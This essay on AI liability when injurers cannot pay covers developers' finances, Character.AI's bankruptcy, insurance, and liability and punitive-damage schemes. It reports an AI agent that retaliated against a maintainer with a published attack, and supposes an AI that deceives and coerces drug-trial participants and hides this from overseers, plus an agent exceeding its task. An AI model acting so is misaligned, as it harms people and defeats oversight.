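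AI companies may not need to move risky work into small firms, because small firms already do it. Thousands of start-ups build products on larger companies' models, and some take on work that larger companies avoid. Noam Shazeer, who left Google and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI, has said that large companies thought launching such products was too risky for their brands. He was talking about reputation, not damages, but the result was similar, because a company with much less to lose offered the product.

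### A sudden bill for $20 billion

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asks whether the leading AI developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion. That figure is roughly the most that a company could hope to insure, not an estimate of how much harm AI could do. The largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them.

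Using figures from mid-2025, Trout finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have raised $20 billion, since each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups could not have raised that much. Trout values Imbue at about $1 billion, Mistral at $6 billion and Scale AI at $13 billion, so even selling the whole company would not have been enough for any of them. Much of what makes these companies valuable would also be hard to sell after a disaster, because it consists of software, a brand and the skills of employees who are free to leave.

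Trout was unsure about the companies in between. OpenAI probably did not have $20 billion in cash, but it might have raised the money if its investors had stayed calm. Anthropic was in a similar position on a smaller scale. Trout considered xAI safer, partly because its backer, Elon Musk, was worth about $374 billion. This overstates xAI's ability to pay, because a shareholder, however rich, does not normally owe a company's debts. Anyone xAI harmed could not have counted on Musk choosing to rescue the company.

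Trout was surprised to conclude that other distortions matter more than inability to pay, which Trout's earlier work, like Weil's, had treated as the industry's main distortion. Companies are racing for market share, and some of their leaders believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first will shape the future of humanity. A company pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefits. Founders tend to be overconfident. For a start-up that is losing money quickly, falling behind its competitors is a more immediate threat than a rare disaster.

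Trout also objects to the standard model of the judgment-proof problem because it assumes that an injurer cares only about the money it has now. A company also cares about its future profits, and its leaders care about things other than money. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident.

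That may well be right, but it doesn't show that inability to pay is unimportant. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion at the time, so they already stood to lose far more than $20 billion. Extra cash would have helped victims to collect, but it would not have greatly increased what the owners had at stake. The same experiment would give a different answer for a start-up worth $1 billion. The result also depends on the size of the bill. A limit set by what insurers can cover makes sense for judging how much compulsory insurance could achieve, which is Trout's main subject, but it is less informative about a $200 billion catastrophe.

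Competition and inability to pay can also make each other worse. If a company gains by releasing a model early, the prospect of paying for an accident is one of the few costs that offset the gain. If the company couldn't pay, most of that cost would disappear.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Trout's figures for the two best-known start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI, are out of date. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Ortutay (2026) gives further details in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. OpenAI filed for its IPO confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so its figures come from press reports. Dina (2026) collects many of these figures in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash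 burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same period | $567 million | About $13.5 billion |
| Cash | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including short-term investments and an unused credit line | Not public; the company expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 |
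| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion, with about $70 billion due within a year | Reportedly $750 billion by 2030 |
| Market value | About $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion, in a funding round still open |

These figures measure different things. Revenue is the money coming in, most of which a company may already need for its bills. Cash is what it could pay in damages immediately. Commitments are payments it has promised to make later. Market value is what investors think the company is worth, and it can help pay victims only if someone agrees to buy new shares or lend against it.

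Anthropic now passes the $20 billion test. It sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion on top of its earlier $146.6 billion. Dina puts the sale higher, at more than $100 billion. On the lower figure, $20 billion is about 9 per cent of the money available. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that by the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash.

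A $200 billion catastrophe would be much harder to pay for. If Anthropic first repaid its $6.2 billion of debt and met the $70 billion of commitments due within a year, while earning nothing, it would have about $150 billion left, including the credit line, which lenders might refuse to honour after a disaster. It would have to borrow the other $50 billion or raise it by selling new shares. At its current market value, those shares would amount to less than 4 per cent of the company, but the share price would be far lower after such an accident.

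If Anthropic failed to raise the money and went bankrupt, its commitments would reduce what victims received. Suppliers could claim compensation for broken contracts, although they could reduce their losses by renting much of the computing power to someone else. Suppose their remaining claims came to $220 billion, about a quarter of the total commitments. The $150 billion would then have to cover those claims as well as the victims' $200 billion, paying about 36 cents on the dollar. Victims would receive about $71 billion, compared with the full $150 billion if suppliers had no claims. The commitments may be larger than the table shows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments outside the stated total.

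OpenAI's position is less clear because it has not published its cash balance, so nobody outside the company and its investors can say whether it has $20 billion to spare. At its present rate of spending, that sum would last about five months. The company had no debt in June, according to Dina's *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (2026). Its revenue had reached about $50 billion a year by the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below target, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its commitments at $750 billion.

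Trout thought that OpenAI might meet a $20 billion liability by raising more capital. OpenAI has spent the autumn trying to raise exactly that amount and has had to give investors more time, even though the sum is only 1.6 per cent of its claimed value and they would be paying for growth. Raising $20 billion to compensate the victims of its own product would surely be harder, although its owners have much more than that to lose.

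Compensating victims requires the company to have cash, while deterrence depends on how much its owners expect to lose. Anthropic's shareholders have $1.4 trillion at stake, so a $200 billion judgment that the company survived and paid would cost them the full $200 billion, which gives them reason to prevent it. The incentive becomes too weak once the harm exceeds what the company is worth, and the accident itself could lower that value before any court ruled. If customers left and regulators closed the service, shareholders might lose most of their money anyway. That prospect would also make them careful, but the loss would depend on how the public reacted, not on how much harm the victims suffered.

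Trout predicted that the start-ups would probably turn out either very judgment-proof (unable to pay damages) or not judgment-proof at all. Anthropic has since become able to pay a bill of $20 billion, while Character.AI turned out to be very judgment-proof even for bills hundreds of times smaller.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI ran a service on which people talked with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with one of its chatbots. Garcia alleged that the product was defective and the company negligent. Other families brought similar suits over teenagers who had died or harmed themselves. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed.

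In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. The cases ended before trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused any of the deaths.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which allows a company to keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business under court supervision. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* mentions both the families' suits and the company's business problems. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blames its failure to bring in enough cash on its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The papers also describe AI entertainment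 as expensive to develop, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* gives development costs as the company's main explanation.

The public record does not show how much the lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's failure. They probably made it harder to raise money, and the company had to pay lawyers and perhaps settlements, but a company with the same computing bills and no lawsuits might have failed too.

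Character.AI reported both assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million in its bankruptcy filing, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). These figures are rough because companies choose from preset ranges when they file. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property, which set the minimum price for a court-supervised auction.

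Families with unpaid claims rank low among the creditors paid from a sale. Under American bankruptcy law, lenders with a right to particular assets get the value of those assets first. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, come next, along with certain unpaid wages and taxes. People injured by the company's product normally rank below all of these, as ordinary unsecured creditors. They share whatever is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, in proportion to their claims. Shareholders come last. The only injury claims Congress has ranked higher are those against people who drove or operated a boat while drunk.

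Suppose the auction raised $32 million. If all of it went to unsecured creditors, they would receive 64 cents on the dollar if their claims totalled $50 million, or 32 cents if they totalled $100 million. In practice, secured lenders and the costs of the case would take some of the money. If they took $12 million and the unsecured claims totalled $100 million, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million. Any other assets would increase that amount, and further injury claims would reduce it.

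The family might also wait a long time. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, so a family that has not settled must file a claim in the bankruptcy. If the company disputes the claim, an ordinary federal court may have to try the case before anyone knows what the claim is worth. Families that received settlement money in early 2026 can probably keep it, but any instalments still due would generally become unsecured claims. The buyer is unlikely to owe the families anything, because bankruptcy courts usually let a buyer take assets free of the old company's debts.

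Families may recover more from others who can pay. An insurer might cover some of the claims, although the terms of any policy are not public. Bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants, so a family that has not settled with Google could still sue it. But to win damages, the family would have to prove that Google itself contributed to the harm, which is harder than proving the case against the company that ran the chatbot.

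Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology, and much of that reportedly went to buying out investors. Two years later, Character.AI valued its remaining assets at no more than $100 million. A company can have far fewer assets when victims collect than when it designed the product. If an accident's effects take years to appear, the company may no longer have the money to pay damages, even if nobody was trying to avoid paying them.

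None of this shows that Character.AI was careless because it expected to go bankrupt. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, while lawsuits were pending and regulators were asking questions. The threat of liability may have contributed to that decision. Fear of new laws, bad publicity and losing its app-store listings may have contributed too, and those three risks would have threatened a company with few assets as much as a rich one.

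### Small deployers and individuals

At the other end of the scale are small firms like the one in the purchasing-agent case, whose two owners have $50,000 in the business's bank account. That is more than most small businesses have. *Cash is King* (2016), a JPMorgan Chase Institute study of 597,000 American small businesses, found that the median one held about $12,100 in cash on an average day, enough to cover 27 days of spending. Without borrowing or selling something, a firm with that much cash could not pay for a loss one-thirtieth the size of the supplier's $400,000 loss.

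Forming a company protects its owners from the company's debts, but not from liability for their own carelessness. If the two owners personally set up the agent without a spending limit or an approval step, the supplier could sue them as well as the firm. This might change their behaviour. On the figures used earlier, strict liability gives them a reason to read the agent's orders every evening only if they have more than about $67,000 to lose. Another $20,000 in personal savings would raise the amount they could lose to $70,000.

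But suing an individual would not usually produce $400,000. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances put the median American family's net worth at $192,900 in 2022, and much of that was in homes and retirement accounts, which creditors often cannot take. Texas and Florida protect a family home of any value, within limits on the size of the land. Federal law generally stops ordinary creditors from taking more than a quarter of a person's take-home pay. A person who still can't pay can usually cancel a debt for careless harm by going bankrupt. Bankruptcy does not cancel debts for deliberate and malicious injury, but someone whose agent corrupts a stranger's catalogue has rarely intended the damage.

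Individuals can now run the same models as large companies for a few dollars a day and give them access to email, payment systems and other people's databases. The cost of an accident depends on what the agent can access, regardless of what its user owns. The supplier's entire loss was $400,000, which Anthropic takes in about every three minutes.

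## Insurance, pooled funds, developer liability and damages for near misses

The two owners of the purchasing agent can't pay the supplier $400,000, but an insurer or the model's developer could. Most remedies for judgment-proof injurers therefore bring in a richer party. This helps victims collect damages, but it makes accidents less likely only if that party can tell whether the injurer is being careful and can do something about it.

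### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A law can bar people from a risky activity unless they own enough to pay for the harm or have insurance to make up the difference. American drivers and firms that transport hazardous waste often face such rules. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares a pure asset requirement with one that people can meet by insuring.

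A minimum asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but it doesn't make anyone who already meets it more careful. It also keeps out some poor people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, so Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

Compulsory insurance lets poorer people take part if they can afford the premium, and can make them more careful. Suppose someone with $100,000 in assets could lower the chance of a very large accident by 0.1 percentage points. Without insurance, this precaution reduces their expected loss by $100. If they must buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer can see how careful they are, it also lowers their premium by $500. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement.

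When insurers can't observe how careful people are, premiums don't depend on care, and insurance makes people less careful. This is true even of people whom an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $200,000 might owe $1 million after an accident. If they pay a $30,000 premium for $500,000 of cover, an accident would still bankrupt them, but they would have only $170,000 left to lose. A minimum asset requirement can then be a better rule than compulsory insurance.

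Whether insurance would make operators of AI agents more careful depends on whether the insurer can check their precautions. An insurer can check whether an agent's settings limit its spending or stop it from deleting records. It would struggle to check whether somebody reads the agent's orders before approving them. The small Texas drillers who had to post bonds polluted less, but an inspector can see whether a driller has plugged a well, so that result may not apply to precautions that are hard to check.

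Shavell adds that these requirements tend to do harm when the victims are the firm's own customers, who can consider a known risk when deciding what to buy. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore strongest when the victims are strangers, such as the supplier.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurers must also be willing to sell the cover, and many are becoming less willing. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes one that excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The clause's definition of generative AI covers any model that learns from data and can create text, images or code, which would include the models behind most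 AI agents. The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion that it calls "absolute", according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026).

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain one. In July, a Verisk vice president who helped write AI exclusion clauses told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). According to Carrier Management (2026), the extent of adoption would probably not be clear until businesses began to renew their policies. Jones Day thinks that cyber or property insurance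 may still pay when, for example, an AI failure at a logistics platform interrupts a business.

These exclusions make insurance less likely to spread unless the law requires it, and a requirement introduced now would leave many firms looking for cover that few insurers sell. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout names several start-ups that are trying to fill the gap, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

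### Whether insurers would make AI safer

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are sceptical of this approach, drawing on the record of insurance against cyberattacks. Schwarcz had earlier collected cases from several industries in which insurers failed to make their customers more careful. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the main failings critics have found: insurers charged too little in order to win customers, failed to coordinate, and encouraged policyholders to protect themselves from lawsuits by ticking boxes or hiding information.

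Cyber insurance has had some success too. Insurers grew nervous in the 2010s because they couldn't assess the risk of attacks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits pressure from insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a standard precaution. This precaution fits Shavell's model because insurers can easily check whether a company uses it, but nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a new AI model will deceive its users.

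Trout answers the critics by proposing a narrow requirement that a few leading developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would not let a developer rely solely on a captive, an insurer it owns, because a captive may add no outside money. Trout thinks a broader requirement, covering routine AI risks and letting companies choose any insurer, would do little for safety. Trout's employer did not fund the study but would probably gain from a bigger market for AI insurance.

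A single insurer has a better reason to invest in safety than competing insurers do. Competitors can copy research that one insurer pays for, and customers can leave an insurer that inspects strictly for a more lenient one. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites the American nuclear industry as a precedent. One insurance pool covers the plants' liability to the public, and its engineers regularly inspect the plants. A mutual owned by the power companies requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

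This is good evidence that an industry body can discipline its members. It is weaker evidence about insurance, because nuclear plants also answered to a regulator that could shut them down. An AI mutual would have only a handful of members and, ideally, no catastrophes to learn from, whereas cyber insurers had many customers and a steady flow of claims. Trout expects the mutual to do as nuclear insurers do and study how accidents could happen instead of relying on past claims. But nuclear engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how an AI model can fail.

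Compulsory insurance also can't replace liability. As Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group, insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks unless the companies are liable. If victims can't prove who caused the harm, an insurer expects to pay few claims and has little reason to inspect the companies it insures.

### The nuclear model

In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to insure up to the limit. As of 2024, a large plant had to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. No accident has been large enough to require those contributions.

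Trout proposes similar rules for AI accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, nobody else would be liable, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Making one party liable saves legal costs and spares insurers from covering several companies for the same accident. But it gives deployers no reason to be careful. Trout thinks this matters less as AI systems become more autonomous and deployers control them less.

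A cap on liability need not weaken deterrence because, as Trout points out, a company's assets already limit what it can lose. If the law sets the cap well above those assets and requires insurance up to the cap, the company must pay for more of the risk than before. Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the comparison with nuclear power, arguing that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe and can write rules that require it, but that nobody knows how to do this for AI of any level of capability. Weil therefore wants developers or their private insurers to bear the risk of the largest accidents, and thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

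Trout suggests that raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would reduce AI development without making companies more careful. Trout gives no data for this claim. Even if it is right, it only partly answers Weil, who thinks slower development is often a desirable result of liability. They disagree partly about how much society would lose if developers slowed down.

### Making the developer pay for a poor deployer

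The law could let victims collect from the developer instead of requiring a poor deployer to insure. Economists have studied a similar rule for banks. In 1986, an American court held a bank liable for cleaning up a polluted site that it effectively owned, which meant that lenders might have to pay for their borrowers' pollution. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, shows that holding lenders liable can cause more accidents, although one might expect it to make them insist on safer borrowers.

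Suppose a firm borrows $40,000 for a project that will earn $100,000, or nothing if there is an accident. An accident would also do $200,000 of harm to the neighbours, which the firm couldn't pay for. The owner can cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent by making an effort equivalent to a personal cost of $2,800.

If the lender isn't liable, it breaks even by asking for about $42,100 when the project succeeds, which leaves the owner about $57,900. The effort raises the owner's chance of keeping this money by 5 percentage points. That is worth nearly $2,900, so the owner makes the effort. If the lender must pay for the neighbours' losses, it has to ask for at least $52,600, because it can recover the cost only when there is no accident. The owner then keeps at most $47,400 and gains less than $2,400 from the effort, so the owner stops making it and accidents become twice as likely.

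Pitchford finds that partial lender liability works best. Some liability leads lenders to make owners invest more of their own money, which gives the owners more to lose. But full liability takes away too much of the reward for avoiding accidents. Requiring owners to put in a minimum amount of capital is equally efficient.

Two comments published in 2001 disputed how general this result is, and Hiriart and Martimort (2005) summarise both in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*. Balkenborg showed that increasing the lender's liability can help if the lender has most of the bargaining power. Such a lender can take most of the firm's profit, but if it must pay for accidents, it gains by leaving the owner a larger share as a reward for preventing them. Lewis and Sappington, in a comment also called *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (2001), found a similar benefit when accidents can vary in size.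 Pitchford (2001) agreed in his reply that rich and powerful lenders reduce the problem. But he gave examples in which the problem persists because the firm can respond in more than one way, and he thought that monitoring might matter more than the terms of the loan.

Unlike Pitchford's lender, an AI developer usually charges for each request, whether or not an accident follows, so it doesn't have to recover its losses only from the customers who avoid accidents. Higher prices would still leave deployers with slightly less to lose, as insurance premiums do. Developers also have, at least over small customers, the bargaining power that made Balkenborg more optimistic. For example, two people who sell coffee-machine parts can't negotiate with any of the few companies whose models most agents use.

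A lender can usually make a project safer only by influencing the borrower. A developer can also change the product, for instance by training the model to ask before it edits somebody else's records. One such change protects potential victims of every deployer that uses the model. A developer that hosts the model can also see many of the requests. This matters because making a guarantor liable improves welfare only if the guarantor knows more about the firm than the state does, as Tirole (2009) explains in *From Pigou to Extended Liability*.

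The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download. Its developer can't see the requests, withdraw access or charge careless users more. Even a developer that hosts its model knows little about whether a customer keeps backups or reads the agent's orders. If it charges everyone the same price, careful customers pay for careless ones. Full liability could also lead a developer to move the model into a subsidiary with few assets, which would recreate the problem of unpayable damages.

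### Rival developers as guarantors

The developer itself may be unable to pay for the largest accidents. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other companies building the most capable models pay the remainder. The proposal is based on the associations through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power use and AI revenue.

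Victims would have several companies to collect from, and each company would have a reason to watch its rivals. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman imagines developers agreeing on audits, sharing safety tools or forming a mutual insurer. The paper cites large American law firms, many of which insure one another even though they compete for clients.

Sharing damages might make a company more reckless, since its rivals would pay part of them. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should owe nothing until the company that caused the catastrophe has used up all its assets. Sharing then does not change the company's own incentive, because it would lose all its assets after a very large accident with or without the scheme. Any extra care has to come from pressure by its rivals.

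The companies might find it hard to put that pressure on each other. A competitor could refuse a safety audit, which would give them information about its next product. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law, which would allow the companies to cooperate but wouldn't compel them to. The formula for dividing the bill could also reward safety more. A company that improves its tests doesn't use less computing power or earn less revenue as a result, so its share would stay the same.

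The rivals might be short of money at the same time. Tirole studies firms that guarantee one another and finds that making the survivors pay can help if they are likely to be financially strong, but is a mistake if one firm's failure tends to come when the others are weak too. An AI catastrophe would probably weaken every developer at once, because it would frighten their customers, investors and regulators. Friedman also considers starting payments before a company fails, so that it can survive and finish valuable safety work, but this would weaken the incentive protected by the stricter rule of paying only after a failure.

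### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making defendants in smaller cases pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm. This doesn't require anyone to pay for the catastrophe itself.

In Weil's example, an AI system is running a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, far more than anyone could pay. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each claimant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

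This charges the defendant the right amount only if such a release was certain to produce a small accident. If it produces one only a tenth of the time, the defendant expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. Weil gives a fuller formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A claimant's punitive damages are

*N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*,

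where *N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, *C<sub>P</sub>* is the claimant's own compensation and *C<sub>T</sub>* is all the compensable harm that the system was expected to cause. If the drug trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, *C<sub>T</sub>* is $1 million instead of $10 million, and the claimants together receive $20 billion. The defendant then expects to pay $2 billion, as it should. Weil also suggests, however, that courts could estimate *C<sub>T</sub>* from the harm the system actually did, which would bring the award back down to $2 billion and the expected payment to $200 million.

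The last part of the formula compares how closely different accidents are linked to the catastrophe. *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of this value across all compensable harms. A company therefore gains less from preventing small, embarrassing accidents that have little to do with the catastrophe.

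American law restricts punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, which few claimants could prove against an AI developer. The Supreme Court has also held that very large awards can violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples and that legislatures could change the rules. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and give companies fair warning of how courts will calculate the damages, but it couldn't override the Constitution.

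The other main objection is that nobody knows whether the risk was 0.2 per cent. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers regulation because it seems to avoid estimating the risk. It is less reassuring to a defendant, who would owe $1.8 billion more if the jury put the risk at 0.2 per cent rather than 0.02 per cent.

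Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries' estimates to vary so much that companies may find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Trout would have the government charge developers a fee before each training run, without waiting for a small accident, and use a survey of experts to estimate the risk. Trout criticizes the fees nuclear operators once paid for government cover because they depended on a plant's maximum output, so running the plant more safely didn't reduce them. Tying the AI fee to the computing power used, as Trout recommends, could repeat that fault.

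In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that punitive damages won't work for dangers that are unlikely to give a warning. An AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might avoid revealing itself in a clinical trial. Punitive damages can also be too large to pay, which is the problem they are meant to solve, because a company with $1 billion can pay neither $2 billion nor $20 billion.

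### The purchasing agent and a $200 billion catastrophe

Compulsory insurance could work well for the two owners if the insurer could check that they read the agent's orders. Suppose they must be able to pay the supplier's full $400,000. Running the agent would cost them $10,000 a year if they read the orders, including their time, and $20,000 if they didn't. If the agent saved them only $6,000 in wages, as it does now, they would give it up, as they should. If it saved them $15,000, they would keep it and read the orders. An insurer that couldn't check would have to charge them as if they didn't read the orders, and they would give up an agent worth having.

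Such an insurer could also make a richer firm less careful. Suppose a firm with $70,000 at stake uses the same agent. It currently reads its orders because doing so reduces its expected losses by $2,100 a year and takes time worth $2,000. If the law made it insure up to $400,000, the premium would be at least $6,700, leaving it about $63,300 to lose. Reading would then save it only about $1,900, less than the time is worth. If the agent was still worth using despite the premium, the firm would keep it and stop reading the orders.

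Developer liability is more promising for this accident, because the developer hosts the model. The developer could pay the $350,000 that the owners can't, and could train the model not to change a supplier's catalogue without permission. It couldn't make the owners read their orders, but they would still lose their $50,000 first, so they would be about as careful as they are now.

The proposals designed for catastrophes would help little in this case. The nuclear rules wouldn't normally apply to a $400,000 accident, and if they did, they would free the owners from liability. Friedman's scheme is unnecessary when the developer can pay on its own. A jury might award near-miss damages, which only the developer could pay, if it thought the model's tendency to exceed its task indicated a much larger danger. But a part-number mix-up and a password that gave too much access are weak evidence of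 that.

The $200 billion catastrophe is a harder test. The developer with $5 billion again chooses among three safety regimes, which carry a 1, 0.5 or 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The table shows the developer's expected total cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Developer's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| No remedy | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic |
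| Must be able to pay $20 billion; insurer can observe safety | 210 | 150 | 220 | Advanced |
| Rivals pay the remaining $195 billion | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic, unless rivals intervene |
| Near-miss damages; a small accident always comes first | 2,010 | 1,050 | 400 | Comprehensive |
| Near-miss damages; a small accident comes first one time in ten | 255 | 172.5 | 224.5 | Advanced |

Insurance of $20 billion would halve the risk, but the developer would choose the comprehensive regime only if it were required to be able to pay $37.5 billion. Catastrophe bonds might supply some of the difference. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors would put up money in advance in return for regular payments from the developer, and the money would be available if a defined catastrophe occurred. If the insurer couldn't distinguish one safety regime from another, though, the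 developer would stay with the basic one. Even if the insurance paid in full, victims would receive only a tenth of their losses.

Enough insurance is also hard to find under the nuclear model, and a low cap on liability could make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's shareholders have far more than $200 billion to lose, so on these figures a company like Anthropic would already choose the comprehensive regime. If the law capped its liability at the $20 billion that insurers might cover, it would choose the advanced regime, and the risk of catastrophe would be five times as high. Trout therefore wants the cap set well above what companies can pay. The law could also hold a poorer developer's financiers liable, but they resemble Pitchford's lender much more closely than a developer does, because their return depends on the developer's profits.

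Friedman's scheme would give the rivals a strong reason to act. Moving the developer from the basic to the comprehensive regime would cost an extra $190 million and reduce the rivals' combined expected bill by about $1.76 billion. With four equally risky rivals, each would save about $440 million, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole improvement, although each would prefer that another pay. If the catastrophe happened anyway, each would owe almost $49 billion. Anthropic might be able to pay that, but OpenAI has struggled this autumn to raise $20 billion.

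Near-miss damages do best in the table if a warning always comes and the jury estimates the risk correctly. The last row assumes that courts charge the expected harm without adjusting for how rarely a warning comes. Courts could correct for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but under the basic regime the developer would then owe $19.5 billion, nearly four times what it owns.

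## Operators who cannot be found or reached

Insurance and guarantees help victims only once they know whom to claim against. When an AI agent causes harm, the victim may never learn who its operator (the person or firm that deployed it and keeps it running) is. The victim may know the operator's name but be unable to enforce a judgment in the country where the operator lives. Even if local courts can reach the operator, a lawsuit may cost more than it would recover. In each case even a rich operator can expect to pay nothing. These obstacles need separate remedies, such as a register of agents to identify operators and a treaty to enforce judgments abroad.

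### Agents on people's own computers

OpenClaw is a free, open-source scaffold that people run on their own computers or rented servers, with whichever company's model they like. Its agents start work on a schedule, keep a memory of earlier sessions and send messages for their users on WhatsApp, Slack and other services (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). OpenClaw became the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

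A company that hosts an agent knows which customer's account the agent is working for. An OpenClaw agent uses whatever email addresses, accounts and servers its operator has set up, so a stranger it harms may see only an invented name.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the code was clearly AI-generated and the account's profile suggested a link to OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then researched Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

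Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, wrote a few days later that nobody had claimed the agent. On his blog, The Shamblog, he used GitHub's public records to reconstruct its working hours. The account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This was good evidence that the software was working without a person, but it did not help identify whose software it was.

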